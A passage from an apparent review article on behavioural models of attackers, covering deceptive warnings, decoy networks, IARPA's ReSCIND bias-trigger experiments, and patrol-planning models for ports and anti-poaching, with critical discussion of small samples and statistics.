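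Players attacked less often than players had under the fixed rule, but the defender did only marginally better, well short of what the simulations had predicted. Players attacked more unwatched computers freely because the program used more truthful blocks than expected. The comparison is loose because these players earned 1 cent a point, while those in the main fixed-rule study earned 2.

About 44% of the players attacked on at least 95% of trials. The program's warnings to them were almost always truthful, so they lost points nearly every time they continued after a warning. An appetite for risk cannot explain attacks that almost always fail. In a survey after the game, almost 23% of these players said they ignored the warnings, and about 10% said they always attacked. Players could ignore the warnings and still gain points overall because attacking a computer was worth about 1.4 points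 on average in the first round.

Among the other 56%, the model predicted attacks accurately and the defender did about as well as expected. But the researchers divided the players by the same behaviour the model was supposed to predict, so removing the people who always attack was bound to improve the fit. A defender would not know in advance who these people are. Cranford and colleagues suggest moving analysts towards the computers these players prefer, so that they start to lose points on average when they ignore the warnings.

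A more elaborate scheme uses the memory model to choose a message on every trial. If an analyst is watching, the program shows whichever message makes an attack more likely, so that the player gets caught. Otherwise it shows the other message. Cranford and colleagues tested this only on simulated players. It cut attacks by 2.7 percentage points, and a larger share of the remaining attacks hit watched computers.

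In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) considered attackers who may miss a warning or see one that is not there. In an experiment with 101 players, they removed 30% of the scheduled warnings at random and added warnings in 10% of the trials that should have had none. They also adjusted the bluffing rate so that continuing after a perceived warning was still worth zero. For the computer in the example, this lowers the chance of a false warning from 56% to 49%.

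Players attacked less often than the model had predicted, and far fewer of them attacked almost every time. They sometimes met an analyst when no warning had appeared, although the instructions had said this could not happen. Players still went on attacking when there was no warning and became more cautious when there was one, even though the natural response would be to distrust the absence of a warning. By the last two rounds, the defender's results were about the same as under the original rule.

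To match this behaviour, the researchers added a mechanism for dwelling on surprising losses. They also had the model store each surprising loss as if a warning had appeared, and assumed that 23% of simulated players ignore warnings. The revised model fits well, but each new experiment has needed new assumptions. A defender who uses the model for a new kind of deception should therefore expect some of its predictions to fail.

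### Disguised machines

Defenders can also disguise real machines, a technique called masking. An intruder who scans the network then sees false information about a machine and may choose a poor target or the wrong attack. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* compared a mathematically optimal set of disguises with a random set, with only 30 players, 15 for each set. Players launched successful attacks more often against the optimal disguises than against the random ones, but the two groups' total scores did not differ.

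The clearest pattern in *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* was a preference for certainty, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. Players of the insider attack game, by contrast, accepted most of the even bets that the warnings offered. Overlapping groups of researchers produced the two games, yet attackers appeared cautious in one and bold in the other. A risk attitude estimated in one deception game is therefore a poor guide to risk attitudes in another, and 15 players per group would be too few to estimate it well.

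Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) studied how to design better disguises in *Designing effective masking strategies for cyberdefense through human experimentation and cognitive models*. Cranford and colleagues (2021), who wrote about both masking and warnings, described the first defences built from data on human choices as slight improvements on those that assume perfect rationality.

### Professional red teams and decoys

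In the experiments described so far, players clicked on pictures of computers. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed the Tularosa study, which put professional red-team members into a working simulated network. Organisations hire red teams to attack their systems and find the weak points. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 123 of the participants.

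Each participant spent a day alone on a copy of the same network of 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the network also held 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed. Some participants read that there might be deception on the network, which was true for one group and false for another. Comparing the four groups separates the effect of the decoys from the effect of believing in them.

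The table shows two measures of progress. EternalBlue is a well-known exploit (a technique for breaking in through a flaw) for Windows machines. The third row gives the number of alerts that EternalBlue attempts on real machines would have triggered in a standard detection system.

| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
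| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successful exploits. They also aimed commands at an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 for those without decoys, and sent a quarter less data to real machines. Six of them stole valuable files, compared with 13 in the groups without decoys, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine, so a defender watching the alerts would have had early warning.

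In the decoy groups, 52% of the commands that named a machine referred to a decoy. Since half of the machines were decoys, random choice would have given 50%. The participants seem to have treated decoys and real machines alike, and the decoys worked mainly by doubling the number of places to look. Even a perfectly rational intruder would waste effort on the decoys, so the result can be explained without any bias or risk attitude.

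Participants who expected deception on a network without decoys did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure. They reported fewer successful exploits (4.8 against 8.4), but their EternalBlue alerts were almost identical. With about 30 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some participants blamed tricks that were not there, and one wrote that the network "was filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy for the belief to take hold. On a real network, ordinary faults and mistakes could pass for traps.

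The warning had clearer effects when decoys were actually present. Participants who had read it touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not. They aimed Metasploit, a common attack toolkit, at twice as many decoys (3.4 against 1.7). They also set off more decoy alerts in total, but most were minor ones from scanning. Eleven of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the uninformed participants.

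Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when the attacker knows about them, because the informed participants wasted time hunting for the deception and made the least progress. The EternalBlue figures support this. But the drop in login attempts could also mean that informed participants got better at avoiding suspicious machines, which matters to a defender who wants intruders to stay on a decoy long enough to reveal their methods. The wording of the warning may matter too, since participants in an earlier pilot study slowed down at the start when told specifically to expect decoys.

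A few of the individual effects could be due to chance, because the researchers tested many measures, left out the comparisons that were not significant, and found several p-values only a little below 0.05. Most measures of the decoys' effect point the same way, which is stronger evidence than any one measure alone.

The study can't measure a risk attitude, because it had no stated odds or payoffs and participants faced no penalty for getting caught. The researchers link their results to several known biases. For example, participants who weren't told about the decoys they faced were more likely than the control group to describe the network as secure, and the researchers suggest that ambiguity may have made them reluctant to act. A simpler explanation is that people whose exploits had failed all day reasonably concluded that the network was well defended. Unlike some later experiments with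 hackers, the study was not designed to trigger particular biases.

Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot", this participant wrote. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) explores how a defender could exploit such suspicion by making real machines look like honeypots, as well as making honeypots look real. The disguise would protect a real machine only if attackers avoid suspected traps. The informed participants in the Tularosa study went looking for traps instead, perhaps because they faced no consequences for finding one.

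## Experiments with skilled hackers

Decoys slowed the professional red teams in the Tularosa study, but the experiment could not show whether any bias had contributed. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who helped to design it, went on to manage ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses), a research programme that aims to find and exploit such biases. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, runs the programme. IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), announced the launch in February 2024. *IARPA Kicks Off Cybersecurity Research Focused on Attackers’ Psychology* (ODNI, 2024) argues that attackers profit from human error while most defences make no use of the attackers' own weaknesses.

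### What the programme asks for

IARPA asked for two kinds of tool in its call for proposals, *Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses (ReSCIND) Program* (2023). A bias trigger is a change to a network that brings out a bias in an attacker. A bias sensor uses data that defenders normally have, such as traffic records and security alerts, to estimate how strongly an attacker shows a bias. IARPA wanted teams to combine sensors and triggers into defences that waste attackers' time, and then write software that chooses among those defences as an attack unfolds. It ruled out tools aimed only at non-human attackers.

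Every team had to study loss aversion and representativeness bias, the habit of judging what something is by how typical the clues look, without considering how common that thing is. Each team also chose at least three other biases. The programme's web page, IARPA's *ReSCIND*, lists five team leaders: Charles River Analytics, GrammaTech, Peraton Labs, Raytheon Technologies Research Center and SRI International. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the non-profit MITRE test their work. Between them they have run more than 20 studies with human participants.

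IARPA set its targets as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A trigger had to reach 0.3 in the first phase, and the finished defences must reach 0.5 in the second phase and 0.7 in the third. Small groups make these targets hard to check. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 requires about 175 people in each group, but the ReSCIND experiments on realistic networks have had about 10 to 20. With 20 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed effect is above about 0.64. Experiments of that size would usually miss a true effect of 0.3, and when they did detect it, they would estimate it at more than twice its real size.

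### Cues in a simulated company network

The largest published test of triggers is GAMBiT (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats), by researchers from Raytheon, the Bulls Run Group and several universities. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, and *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effects on the attackers.

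Each participant spent two eight-hour days trying to break into a private copy of a small company's network and steal valuable data. The network had 38 machines, and 13 of them formed the only complete route to the deepest targets. Participants chose their own methods, kept notes, and reported every hour on what they had tried. All had passed a skills test, which also sorted them into an expert division and an open division. Skilled attackers were hard to find. For the last two rounds, 238 people expressed interest, 64 were scheduled and 42 finished.

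In the first round, in the summer of 2024, 19 participants attacked a network that contained cues meant to trigger biases. In the second round, which began that November, 20 participants attacked the same network without the cues. In February and March 2025, another 22 attacked a version with improved cues in busier parts of the network. The table describes the five cues participants met most often and gives the researchers' counts for a group of 19.

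| Cue | Intended bias | Came across it | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked file of little value | Sunk cost (carrying on because of effort already spent) | 18 | 10 |
| Hint of a quick but risky shortcut | Loss aversion | 17 | 12 |
| Command that did not do what it seemed to | Confirmation bias and sunk cost | 14 | 8 |
| Accounts that looked more powerful than they were | Base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) | 13 | 9 |
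| Files with eye-catching names | Availability (favouring what comes easily to mind) | 10 | 6 |

The clearest overall result is that the cues drew attackers off the route. In the group without cues, 68% of commands went to the 13 machines on the route, compared with 50% in the group with the improved cues (p = 0.003). That is an effect size of about 0.95, above even IARPA's final target. (One sentence in the paper gives the direction the wrong way round, but the averages are clear.)

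The evidence that the cues stopped attackers from getting further is weaker. The researchers ranked how far each participant got from 1 to 12, and most never got past 2. Participants without cues reached a higher median rank, but the p-value was 0.0495, so slightly different results for one or two people could have pushed it above 0.05. Participants with cues also set off more alerts on one early machine (p = 0.038), although the researchers estimate that one cue, the locked file, made attackers less detectable.

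The researchers report about ten tests. If the cues had no effect, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Only two results, the share of commands on the route and one concerning the loss-aversion cue, remain significant at 0.005, a threshold that allows for ten tests. Both compare groups that took part in different months, so any other change in the exercise between November and March would look like an effect of the cues.

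### The loss-aversion cue

The loss-aversion cue was a note that hinted at a shortcut, which might work at once but carried a higher risk of detection, and also mentioned a slower, more dependable method. The designers expected attackers to see the slow method as a loss of time and take the shortcut to avoid it. Participants in the cue group aimed a much larger share of their techniques at the machine that held the note than the control group did (p ≈ 0.002). They also spent longer on this cue and on the misleading accounts than on the other three cues.

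This is good evidence that the note attracted attention but poor evidence of loss aversion, because the control network had no note. Any interesting file might have drawn people to that machine. To isolate loss aversion, the researchers would need a third group whose note offered the same shortcut without making the alternative feel like a loss.

Trying the shortcut first can also make sense for an attacker with no bias. Suppose the shortcut takes five minutes to try and works one time in five, while the slow method takes two hours and always works. Trying the shortcut first then takes an average of 5 + 0.8 × 120 = 101 minutes, compared with 120 for using only the slow method. The risk of detection should make the shortcut less attractive, but these participants faced no penalty for getting caught.

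Tests of other individual cues showed no clear effects. The misleading accounts did not significantly change how often participants used administrator accounts or how long they took to gain higher privileges. The deceptive command did not increase the number of times they reconnected to the machine. Beltz, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the open-ended design, in which several cues sat close together and could affect the same behaviour. This explanation is fair, but it applies equally to the loss-aversion cue.

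### Students with winnings to protect

A more direct test gives attackers something to lose and lets them stop. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, recruited 22 university students with experience of web security or of capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to collect hidden codes. The researchers analysed the results of 17 of the students.

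Each student faced three linked break-ins worth $5, $10 and $20. After each success, the student could stop and keep the money or go on and risk all of it. The researchers warned the students that someone might detect and investigate their attacks. The students did not know that everyone would receive $50 at the end.

Nobody stopped to protect their winnings. Some did not finish all three tasks, but only because they ran out of time. Yang, Grandel and colleagues conclude that the students did not show significant loss aversion. They suggest that curiosity and the intellectual challenge outweighed the fear of losing, but accept that the sums may have been too small to produce loss aversion.

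Confidence could also explain why none of the 17 students stopped, even if they were strongly loss-averse. After two successes, a student holds $15 and can win another $20. Someone who cares only about the average result should go on if the chance of success is above 43%. That threshold rises to 63% with a loss aversion of 2.25, and to 49% with the 1.3 that some recent studies of gambles support. A student who has just solved two problems and thinks the third is 70% likely to work would go on in all three cases. The sample is also small. Even if 16% of such students would stop, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 17 did.

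In a second task, the same students searched one website for eight hidden flaws and were promised $2 for each one they found. The researchers were looking for satisfaction of search, an effect known from radiology in which a doctor who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another. Six of the 17 students said afterwards that they were satisfied and believed they had found everything. These six found about two fewer flaws than the others (p = 0.029).

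The researchers did not manipulate how satisfied the students were, so this result shows a correlation but not a cause. They also identified the bias from the students' own accounts of the search. A student who wrongly believes that nothing is left to find will stop early and report being satisfied, whether or not the earlier finds caused that belief. The students' ratings of their own success had no significant relation to the number of flaws they found, so the useful point for a defender may simply be that intruders cannot tell how much they have missed.

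### Tests by IARPA and the other teams

MITRE and Lawrence Livermore ran a contest in March and April 2025, separately from the teams that build the defences. IARPA's *ReSCIND Phase 1 CTF* (2025) reports on 26 participants who attacked four small networks. Two targeted loss aversion, one by describing the situation in terms of losses and the other in terms of gains. A third targeted base-rate neglect, and the fourth was a baseline with ordinary deception.

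As a group, participants showed "limited susceptibility" to loss aversion when the situation was worded as a loss. Susceptibility was strongly linked to answers on a questionnaire about sunk costs, as the testers had expected. But the samples were too small to test some of the main hypotheses, and the data supported few of the others. This preliminary analysis is the closest to an independent check on the GAMBiT cue, and it does not reproduce a strong effect.

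The wording of a problem is also a doubtful way to measure loss aversion. When all the options in a choice are losses, prospect theory's loss-aversion parameter θ multiplies each of them equally and cannot change which one a person prefers. Any effect of the wording must then come from the curvature of the value function or from probability weighting. A test of θ needs options that mix gains with losses.

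SRI has used similar wording tasks on a larger scale. Its *ASCEND* describes contests with 327 participants from 59 countries, held online and at security conferences in Argentina, Italy and Thailand. The longest lasted 11 hours and had ten challenges, each meant to bring out one bias. SRI also gave questionnaires on bias and personality to more than 2,100 people in 78 countries. The project page explains how SRI compares the attackers' behaviour with these measures but gives no numerical results, so we cannot yet draw conclusions about loss aversion from the contests.

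In a Charles River Analytics experiment, 34 people did a hacking task in which they stood to lose resources they already had, according to IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets*. That risk is closer to the idea of loss aversion than a change of wording is.

Peraton's team began with written scenarios. It gave 420 people with some knowledge of security separate decisions to make, and then gave 111 experts decisions within six stories about an attack. Beltz, Doty and colleagues report that 81% of the biases known from earlier psychology also appeared in the security scenarios. However, someone who shows a bias in written choices may not show it during an attack, because an attacker can test a guess and correct it.

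Peraton then moved its experiments to a working network in July and August 2025. IARPA's *On-Range Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)* lists only 11 to 16 participants for each version of its two scenarios. In one scenario, people who met bias triggers averaged 15 hours and the control group averaged 4. In the other, the averages were 7 hours and 6. The times appear in a list of surveys, so they may include breaks. With 11 people, a few unfinished sessions could also explain much of the larger gap.

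### Reading loss aversion from an attacker's actions

Defenders cannot survey intruders, so ReSCIND's sensors have to infer biases from behaviour. The GAMBiT team built a program that turns network alerts into a list of attack techniques and then estimates the probability of each of five biases. Its rule for loss aversion is that loss-averse attackers prefer actions with a low risk of discovery. Experts made the first estimates of how risky each technique is, which Beltz, Chen and colleagues say need more work.

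Rules of this kind can label sensible behaviour as bias. For example, the program's rule for availability bias gives a higher score to an attacker who targets accounts with names like "admin". The researchers acknowledge that this is rational, because real administrator accounts often have such names. They argue that the information could still help a defender to respond. That is true, since a defender can decide where to put a trap without knowing why attackers go there.

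*Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) uses notes that penetration testers kept during Operation 418, a two-day exercise in which they attacked a simulated corporate network. The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, divide the notes into separate actions and mark those that matched a technique for keeping access in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The model had to give its reasons before each label so that the researchers could check them.

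Hans and colleagues treated frequent use of these techniques as a sign of loss aversion, because someone who fears losing access should work harder to keep it. Participants used about 14 on average, ranging from 6 to 27. The researchers compared these counts with scores on the General Risk Propensity Scale, a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I commonly make risky decisions".

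More cautious people tended to use more techniques for keeping access, but the correlation between risk-taking and the number of techniques (−0.43) was just short of significance (p = 0.065). In a regression that also included skill division and two other scales, each extra point of risk-taking went with about 4.4 fewer techniques (p = 0.045), but the regression as a whole was not significant (p = 0.133). The paper reports a sample of 17 people, though the degrees of freedom in its statistics imply 19. Hans and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say it needs larger samples.

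Even if the link is real, it concerns caution and not loss aversion, because a person can dislike gambling with gains without weighing losses more heavily than gains. The two other scales are closer to prospect theory and measure whether people change their choice when a problem is reworded as a gain or a loss. Neither predicted how often people tried to keep access. Competence and planning could also explain the behaviour, because an attacker who expects to return the next day needs a way back in. Some of the techniques also serve other purposes. Logging in with a working account, one of the three most common, keeps access open but is also a normal way to move around a network.

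### Unknown odds and missing penalties

*Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) argues that loss aversion may be the wrong bias to look for. Models built on prospect theory assume that attackers know the odds or can estimate them reasonably well, but an intruder in an unfamiliar network seldom can. Ambiguity aversion should then matter more, and would lead the intruder to attack standard, well-documented software instead of a custom program whose defences are unknown.

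One group of researchers used a program that looks for moments when an attacker faces something new, complex or unreliable, and counts a retreat to a safer option as ambiguity aversion. They ran it on 1,583 observations from 29 GAMBiT participants and compared it with GAMBiT's own loss-aversion sensor.

| | Ambiguity-aversion model | Loss-aversion model |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability assigned | 0.21 | 0.44 |
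| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Share of observations above 0.5 | 15% | 0% |

Carney and colleagues conclude that loss aversion explained more of the variation in behaviour. Their comparison does not support this, because it shows only that one program produced higher scores than the other. Neither program had to predict what a participant did next, and there was no separate measure of either bias to check the scores against. The loss-aversion score also varied too little to distinguish attackers well.

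Carney and colleagues attribute the lack of ambiguity aversion to the experiment's design. A failed attempt on an unfamiliar system took participants some time but never got them caught or thrown out, so they had little reason to avoid the unknown. Carney and colleagues think participants were more concerned with protecting the access they already had. But attackers who cannot get caught also have less to lose, so the same design should have weakened loss aversion. Carney and colleagues also say that GAMBiT's loss-aversion model mainly captures risk aversion, which makes its higher scores even harder to interpret. They propose an experiment in which a failed attack on an unknown system is likely to end in detection and ejection from the network.

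### Questionnaires as predictors of technique

Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, asked whether questionnaires completed before an attack predict which techniques people use. They studied 33 participants from GAMBiT's second and third rounds and used a language model to sort the network alerts into 11 types of technique. The four predictors were the risk questionnaire from Operation 418, the same two wording scales, and a test of reflective thinking whose questions have tempting wrong answers.

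All four scales predicted technique use, but the effects differed by technique. Bolder people used more techniques for getting into systems and for collecting data, roughly three times as many for each standard deviation on the risk scale. More reflective people scanned less and moved between machines more. Neither the expert division nor the presence of cues had a significant effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that among skilled attackers, ingrained ways of thinking may influence tactics more than experience does.

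The statistical tests behind the result for boldness overstate its significance. Kim and colleagues used Poisson regression, a model for counts that assumes a fixed relation between the average count and its spread. Their counts were 3.64 times as spread out as the model assumes. The model therefore underestimates the uncertainty, which makes their tests less conservative, not more conservative as they say. A standard rough correction divides each individual test statistic by the square root of 3.64, which is about 1.9. With this correction, none of the 12 significant links between a scale and a technique remains significant at the 5% level.

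There are four overall tests, one for each scale. The corrected figures still support a link between technique use and both reflective thinking and one of the two wording scales. For the risk questionnaire, the p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.7. The study therefore gives some evidence that habits of thought affect how people attack, but almost none that their risk attitude does.

The comparison between psychology and expertise is also uneven. The researchers tested whether each scale's effect differed across the 11 types of technique, but for expertise and the cues they tested only whether one group used more techniques in total. An expert who did less scanning and more of something else could have the same total as a novice. Kim and colleagues do advise caution about the result for the cues because the sample was small.

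This also resolves an apparent conflict with the main GAMBiT analysis, in which experts got further and the cues changed where attackers worked, because two groups can use a similar number of techniques on different machines and with different success.

Kim and colleagues could not check whether cautious people work harder to keep access, because the network alerts showed only one of their 33 participants using a technique for doing so. The hackers in Operation 418 reported an average of 14 such techniques in their notes. Attackers usually set these up on the machines themselves, where network sensors detect little. A defender who relies on network alerts would have almost no data on the behaviour that Hans and colleagues propose as a sign of loss aversion.

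### One name for opposite behaviours

The studies seem to disagree about whether hackers are loss-averse, largely because the research teams counted different things as loss aversion.

| Source of the result | People analysed | What counted as loss aversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMBiT cue (Beltz, Chen and colleagues) | 39 in the main comparison | Taking a quick, risky shortcut | More activity on the machine with the cue |
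| GAMBiT sensor (Carney and colleagues) | 29 | Avoiding actions likely to lead to discovery | Middling scores for nearly everyone |
| Operation 418 (Hans and colleagues) | 17 or 19 | Using many techniques for keeping access | More common among cautious people |
| Web security study (Yang, Grandel and colleagues) | 17 | Stopping to protect winnings | Nobody stopped |
| IARPA's contest (IARPA) | 26 | Choosing the path that the designers had marked as biased | Limited susceptibility |

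The GAMBiT cue and the GAMBiT sensor contradict each other: an attacker who takes the risky shortcut is loss-averse by the cue's logic but the reverse by the sensor's rule. The sensor also conflicts with Operation 418. When an attacker sets up a hidden way back into a machine, the sensor lowers its estimate of loss aversion because the move raises the risk of discovery, while Hans and colleagues would raise theirs.

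Prospect theory doesn't settle who is right. An attacker with a foothold in a network may lose access after a restart or password change unless they have a hidden way back in, but a defender may notice it and shut them out. Loss aversion adds weight to both dangers, so we can't tell which course it favours without knowing how likely each danger is and what starting point the attacker judges losses from. None of these studies measured either.

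The theory can also explain almost any result after the fact. If attackers take the shortcut, researchers can say they were avoiding a loss of time, and if they refuse it, that they were avoiding a loss of access. Researchers can prevent this by first measuring each person's loss aversion, using gambles that mix gains and losses, and then predicting who will take the shortcut. Operation 418 came closest to this, but its questionnaires measured willingness to take risks and sensitivity to wording, not loss aversion. Gambles would also be an imperfect measure, because a person's results on one such task are often a poor predictor of their results on another.

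The three studies that inferred biases from behaviour or questionnaires are not independent, because they seem to draw on the same 61 people. Carney and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used GAMBiT participants, and Kim and colleagues describe the Operation 418 analysis as part of the GAMBiT project. An unusual feature of that group or of its network could therefore affect the results of all three studies.

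None of the participants in these experiments risked arrest. Criminals and state hackers may face prison or lose tools and access that took months to build, so they could be far more cautious than people at a paid exercise. They may also be bolder, because the threat of prison has already deterred the most cautious people. It is hard to guess which effect is stronger, so adjusting the results for higher stakes is not enough to apply them to real intruders. The least psychological finding is the most likely to carry over. Attackers spend time on whatever looks promising, and a defender can use this to mislead them.

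IARPA planned stronger tests for the second phase of ReSCIND. Independent teams would run large experiments with security experts and compare each new defence with a network that has only ordinary protection. To succeed, a defence should halve, on average, the number of goals attackers complete. The programme began in 2023 and runs for 45 months, so on the planned timetable its third phase would have started in the second half of 2026. That phase ends with an open online contest, where the automated defences face a much wider range of attackers than the few dozen volunteers who have tested the cues so far.

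## Patrol systems in use and records of real offenders

Some agencies that guard against smugglers and poachers plan patrols with models of human choice. The agencies' records are harder to interpret than experimental results, but they cover offenders who, unlike the hackers in those experiments, can go to prison.

### A port with almost no attacks

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began using a program called PROTECT to schedule its boat patrols in the port of Boston. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) describe it in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* as the first real-world use of quantal response. Like ARMOR, it computes a randomised plan that a watching attacker may learn. Contracted risk analysts set each target's value from the likely economic damage and loss of life. Coverage depends on how long a boat crew spends near the target.

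Nobody had data from which to estimate λ. Coast Guard experts ruled out an attacker who chooses at random and one who always chooses perfectly. They settled on a range of 0.5 to 4, because with Boston's payoffs a λ of 4 already concentrates the attack on a single target. Shieh and colleagues tried values within that range and kept 1.5 as a hedge, because it gave the best average result across the range. A λ of 1.5 implies odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of a target worth one point more than another, whereas the students' choices in the eight-door game implied odds of about 2 to 1.

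In simulations, the quantal plan for a λ of 1.5 protected the port better than the DOBSS plan across the range of λ that the experts thought plausible. Its lead grew when the simulated patrols departed from the schedule or the simulated attacker misjudged the coverage. But because Shieh and colleagues treated Boston as a zero-sum game, the DOBSS plan is also the maximin plan. The quantal plan gives up part of the maximin guarantee to do better on average against attackers who make mistakes. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often real attackers make mistakes, which the simulations assume.

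The Coast Guard's own evaluation compared patrols before and after PROTECT. Before, crews went out far more on some days of the week than on others, and sometimes visited a valuable area less often than a minor one. Afterwards the weekly pattern disappeared, and valuable areas consistently got more visits than minor ones. A team of mock attackers, assigned to think like people with ties to al-Qaeda, judged the patrols a better deterrent than before. Crews also reported more illicit activity, and businesses in the port said the Coast Guard seemed "to be everywhere, all the time".

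All this is good evidence for random schedules that account for each target's value, but ARMOR's method would have produced such schedules too. Some of the improvement may also be due to the better patrol guidance that the mock attackers gave the crews. The Coast Guard was satisfied enough to extend the system to New York in early 2012 and later to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

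A record with no attacks cannot test quantal response. The log-likelihood used to estimate λ adds one term for each recorded attack, so with no attacks it is zero whatever λ is. A λ of 0.5, a λ of 4 and prospect theory all fit such a record equally well. In the two-target example, an attack on A has a probability of 98% with a λ of 4 and 62% with a λ of 0.5, so seeing one would favour the higher value by a factor of only 1.6. The lack of attacks is no evidence for the schedule either, because the quantal formula assumes that people attack something and predicts only which target they choose.

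### Poaching records and the snares nobody finds

Poachers attack often, and rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park have recorded snares, carcasses, campfires and other signs of illegal activity since 2003. The park covers about 2,000 square kilometres. Researchers divide it and the reserves next to it into 2,522 one-square-kilometre cells. For each cell they know the terrain, the distance to roads, rivers and villages, the estimated number of animals and how far rangers have walked there.

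PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) turned these records into patrol plans. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the 2014 paper introducing PAWS used SUQR to model poachers. It used the Bayesian form of SUQR that did badly in the online poaching game. Some early obstacles were unrelated to psychology. In *Artificial intelligence helps rangers protect endangered wildlife* (2019), Tambe recalls that rangers in Malaysia refused to follow the program's routes, which ran in straight lines through dense forest and over slopes.

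SUQR also has no way to represent an attack that nobody notices. Snares are thin wires hidden in grass, and by one estimate rangers remove only about 10% of them. An empty record may mean that nobody poached in the cell, that rangers walked past the snares or that they never went there. CAPTURE, a model from 2016, therefore has two layers, which Kar, Ford and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, set out before proposing a replacement:

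chance of an attack = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

chance that rangers find it = coverage × detectability

Much as in SUQR, the score is a weighted sum of the cell's features, its coverage and whether poachers attacked it in the previous period. Detectability depends on features such as slope and habitat. Unlike SUQR, CAPTURE treats each cell separately, so a higher chance of attack in one cell does not lower the chance in others.

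The records show only the product of the two layers, the chance that poachers attack a cell and the chance that rangers detect the attack. If rangers find snares in a cell in 5% of seasons, poachers may attack it in 10% of seasons and rangers find half of the attacks, or poachers may attack it in half of the seasons and rangers find a tenth. The features and the patrol data only weakly help to separate these cases. CAPTURE sometimes gave 80% of the cells almost a 100% chance of attack. Such a forecast could fit the records if rangers missed nearly every attack, but it is useless for deciding where to send a patrol.

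### Decision trees against the behavioural models

Kar, Ford and colleagues first tried to repair CAPTURE by simplifying its detection layer, replacing the current coverage with the previous period's, and penalising cells that are hard to reach. None of these changes improved its forecasts of attacks. They then dropped the behavioural formula and built INTERCEPT, which takes a majority vote among five decision trees. A decision tree sorts cells with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell is within a certain distance of a road. Two of the five trees also check whether a cell is next to several others that an earlier tree has flagged.

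The table compares forecasts for 2014 and 2015, made from the records of the preceding years. Precision is the share of flagged cells where rangers found poaching, and recall is the share of cells with known poaching that the model flagged. The score is recall squared divided by the share of all cells flagged, so a model that flags everything gets 1. This score suits these data because it does not count a flagged cell as a mistake merely because rangers found nothing there.

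| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Score, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 | Score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 3.52 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE with the previous period's coverage | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| One decision tree | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 2.01 |
| INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 3.46 |

In 2015, CAPTURE flagged more than a third of the cells and INTERCEPT about one in twenty. CAPTURE had an advantage in this comparison, because its standard version uses the coverage of the year it is forecasting. The second row shows the version a planner could use, which did worse in 2015 than flagging the whole park.

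Not every generic method beat CAPTURE, though. In 2014, a single decision tree scored only half as much. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, scored 1.18 and 0.72 in the two years, and logistic regression predicted no attacks. Kar and colleagues tested 193 variants of 41 models and appear to have picked the best combination of trees by its results on the test years, which would inflate its score. They also removed about 10% of the test data, consisting of cells whose outcomes differed from those of cells with the same features in the training years.

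*Taking it for a Test Drive*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, adds a useful baseline that flags every cell where rangers had found poaching during the training years. On F1, which combines precision and recall, this baseline scored 0.40, 0.52 and 0.56 for 2014, 2015 and 2016. A large collection of decision trees scored 0.58, 0.61 and 0.68 on the same data. The trees predict better, but much of what can be predicted is that poachers return to the same places, and a model can do fairly well without representing a poacher's decision.

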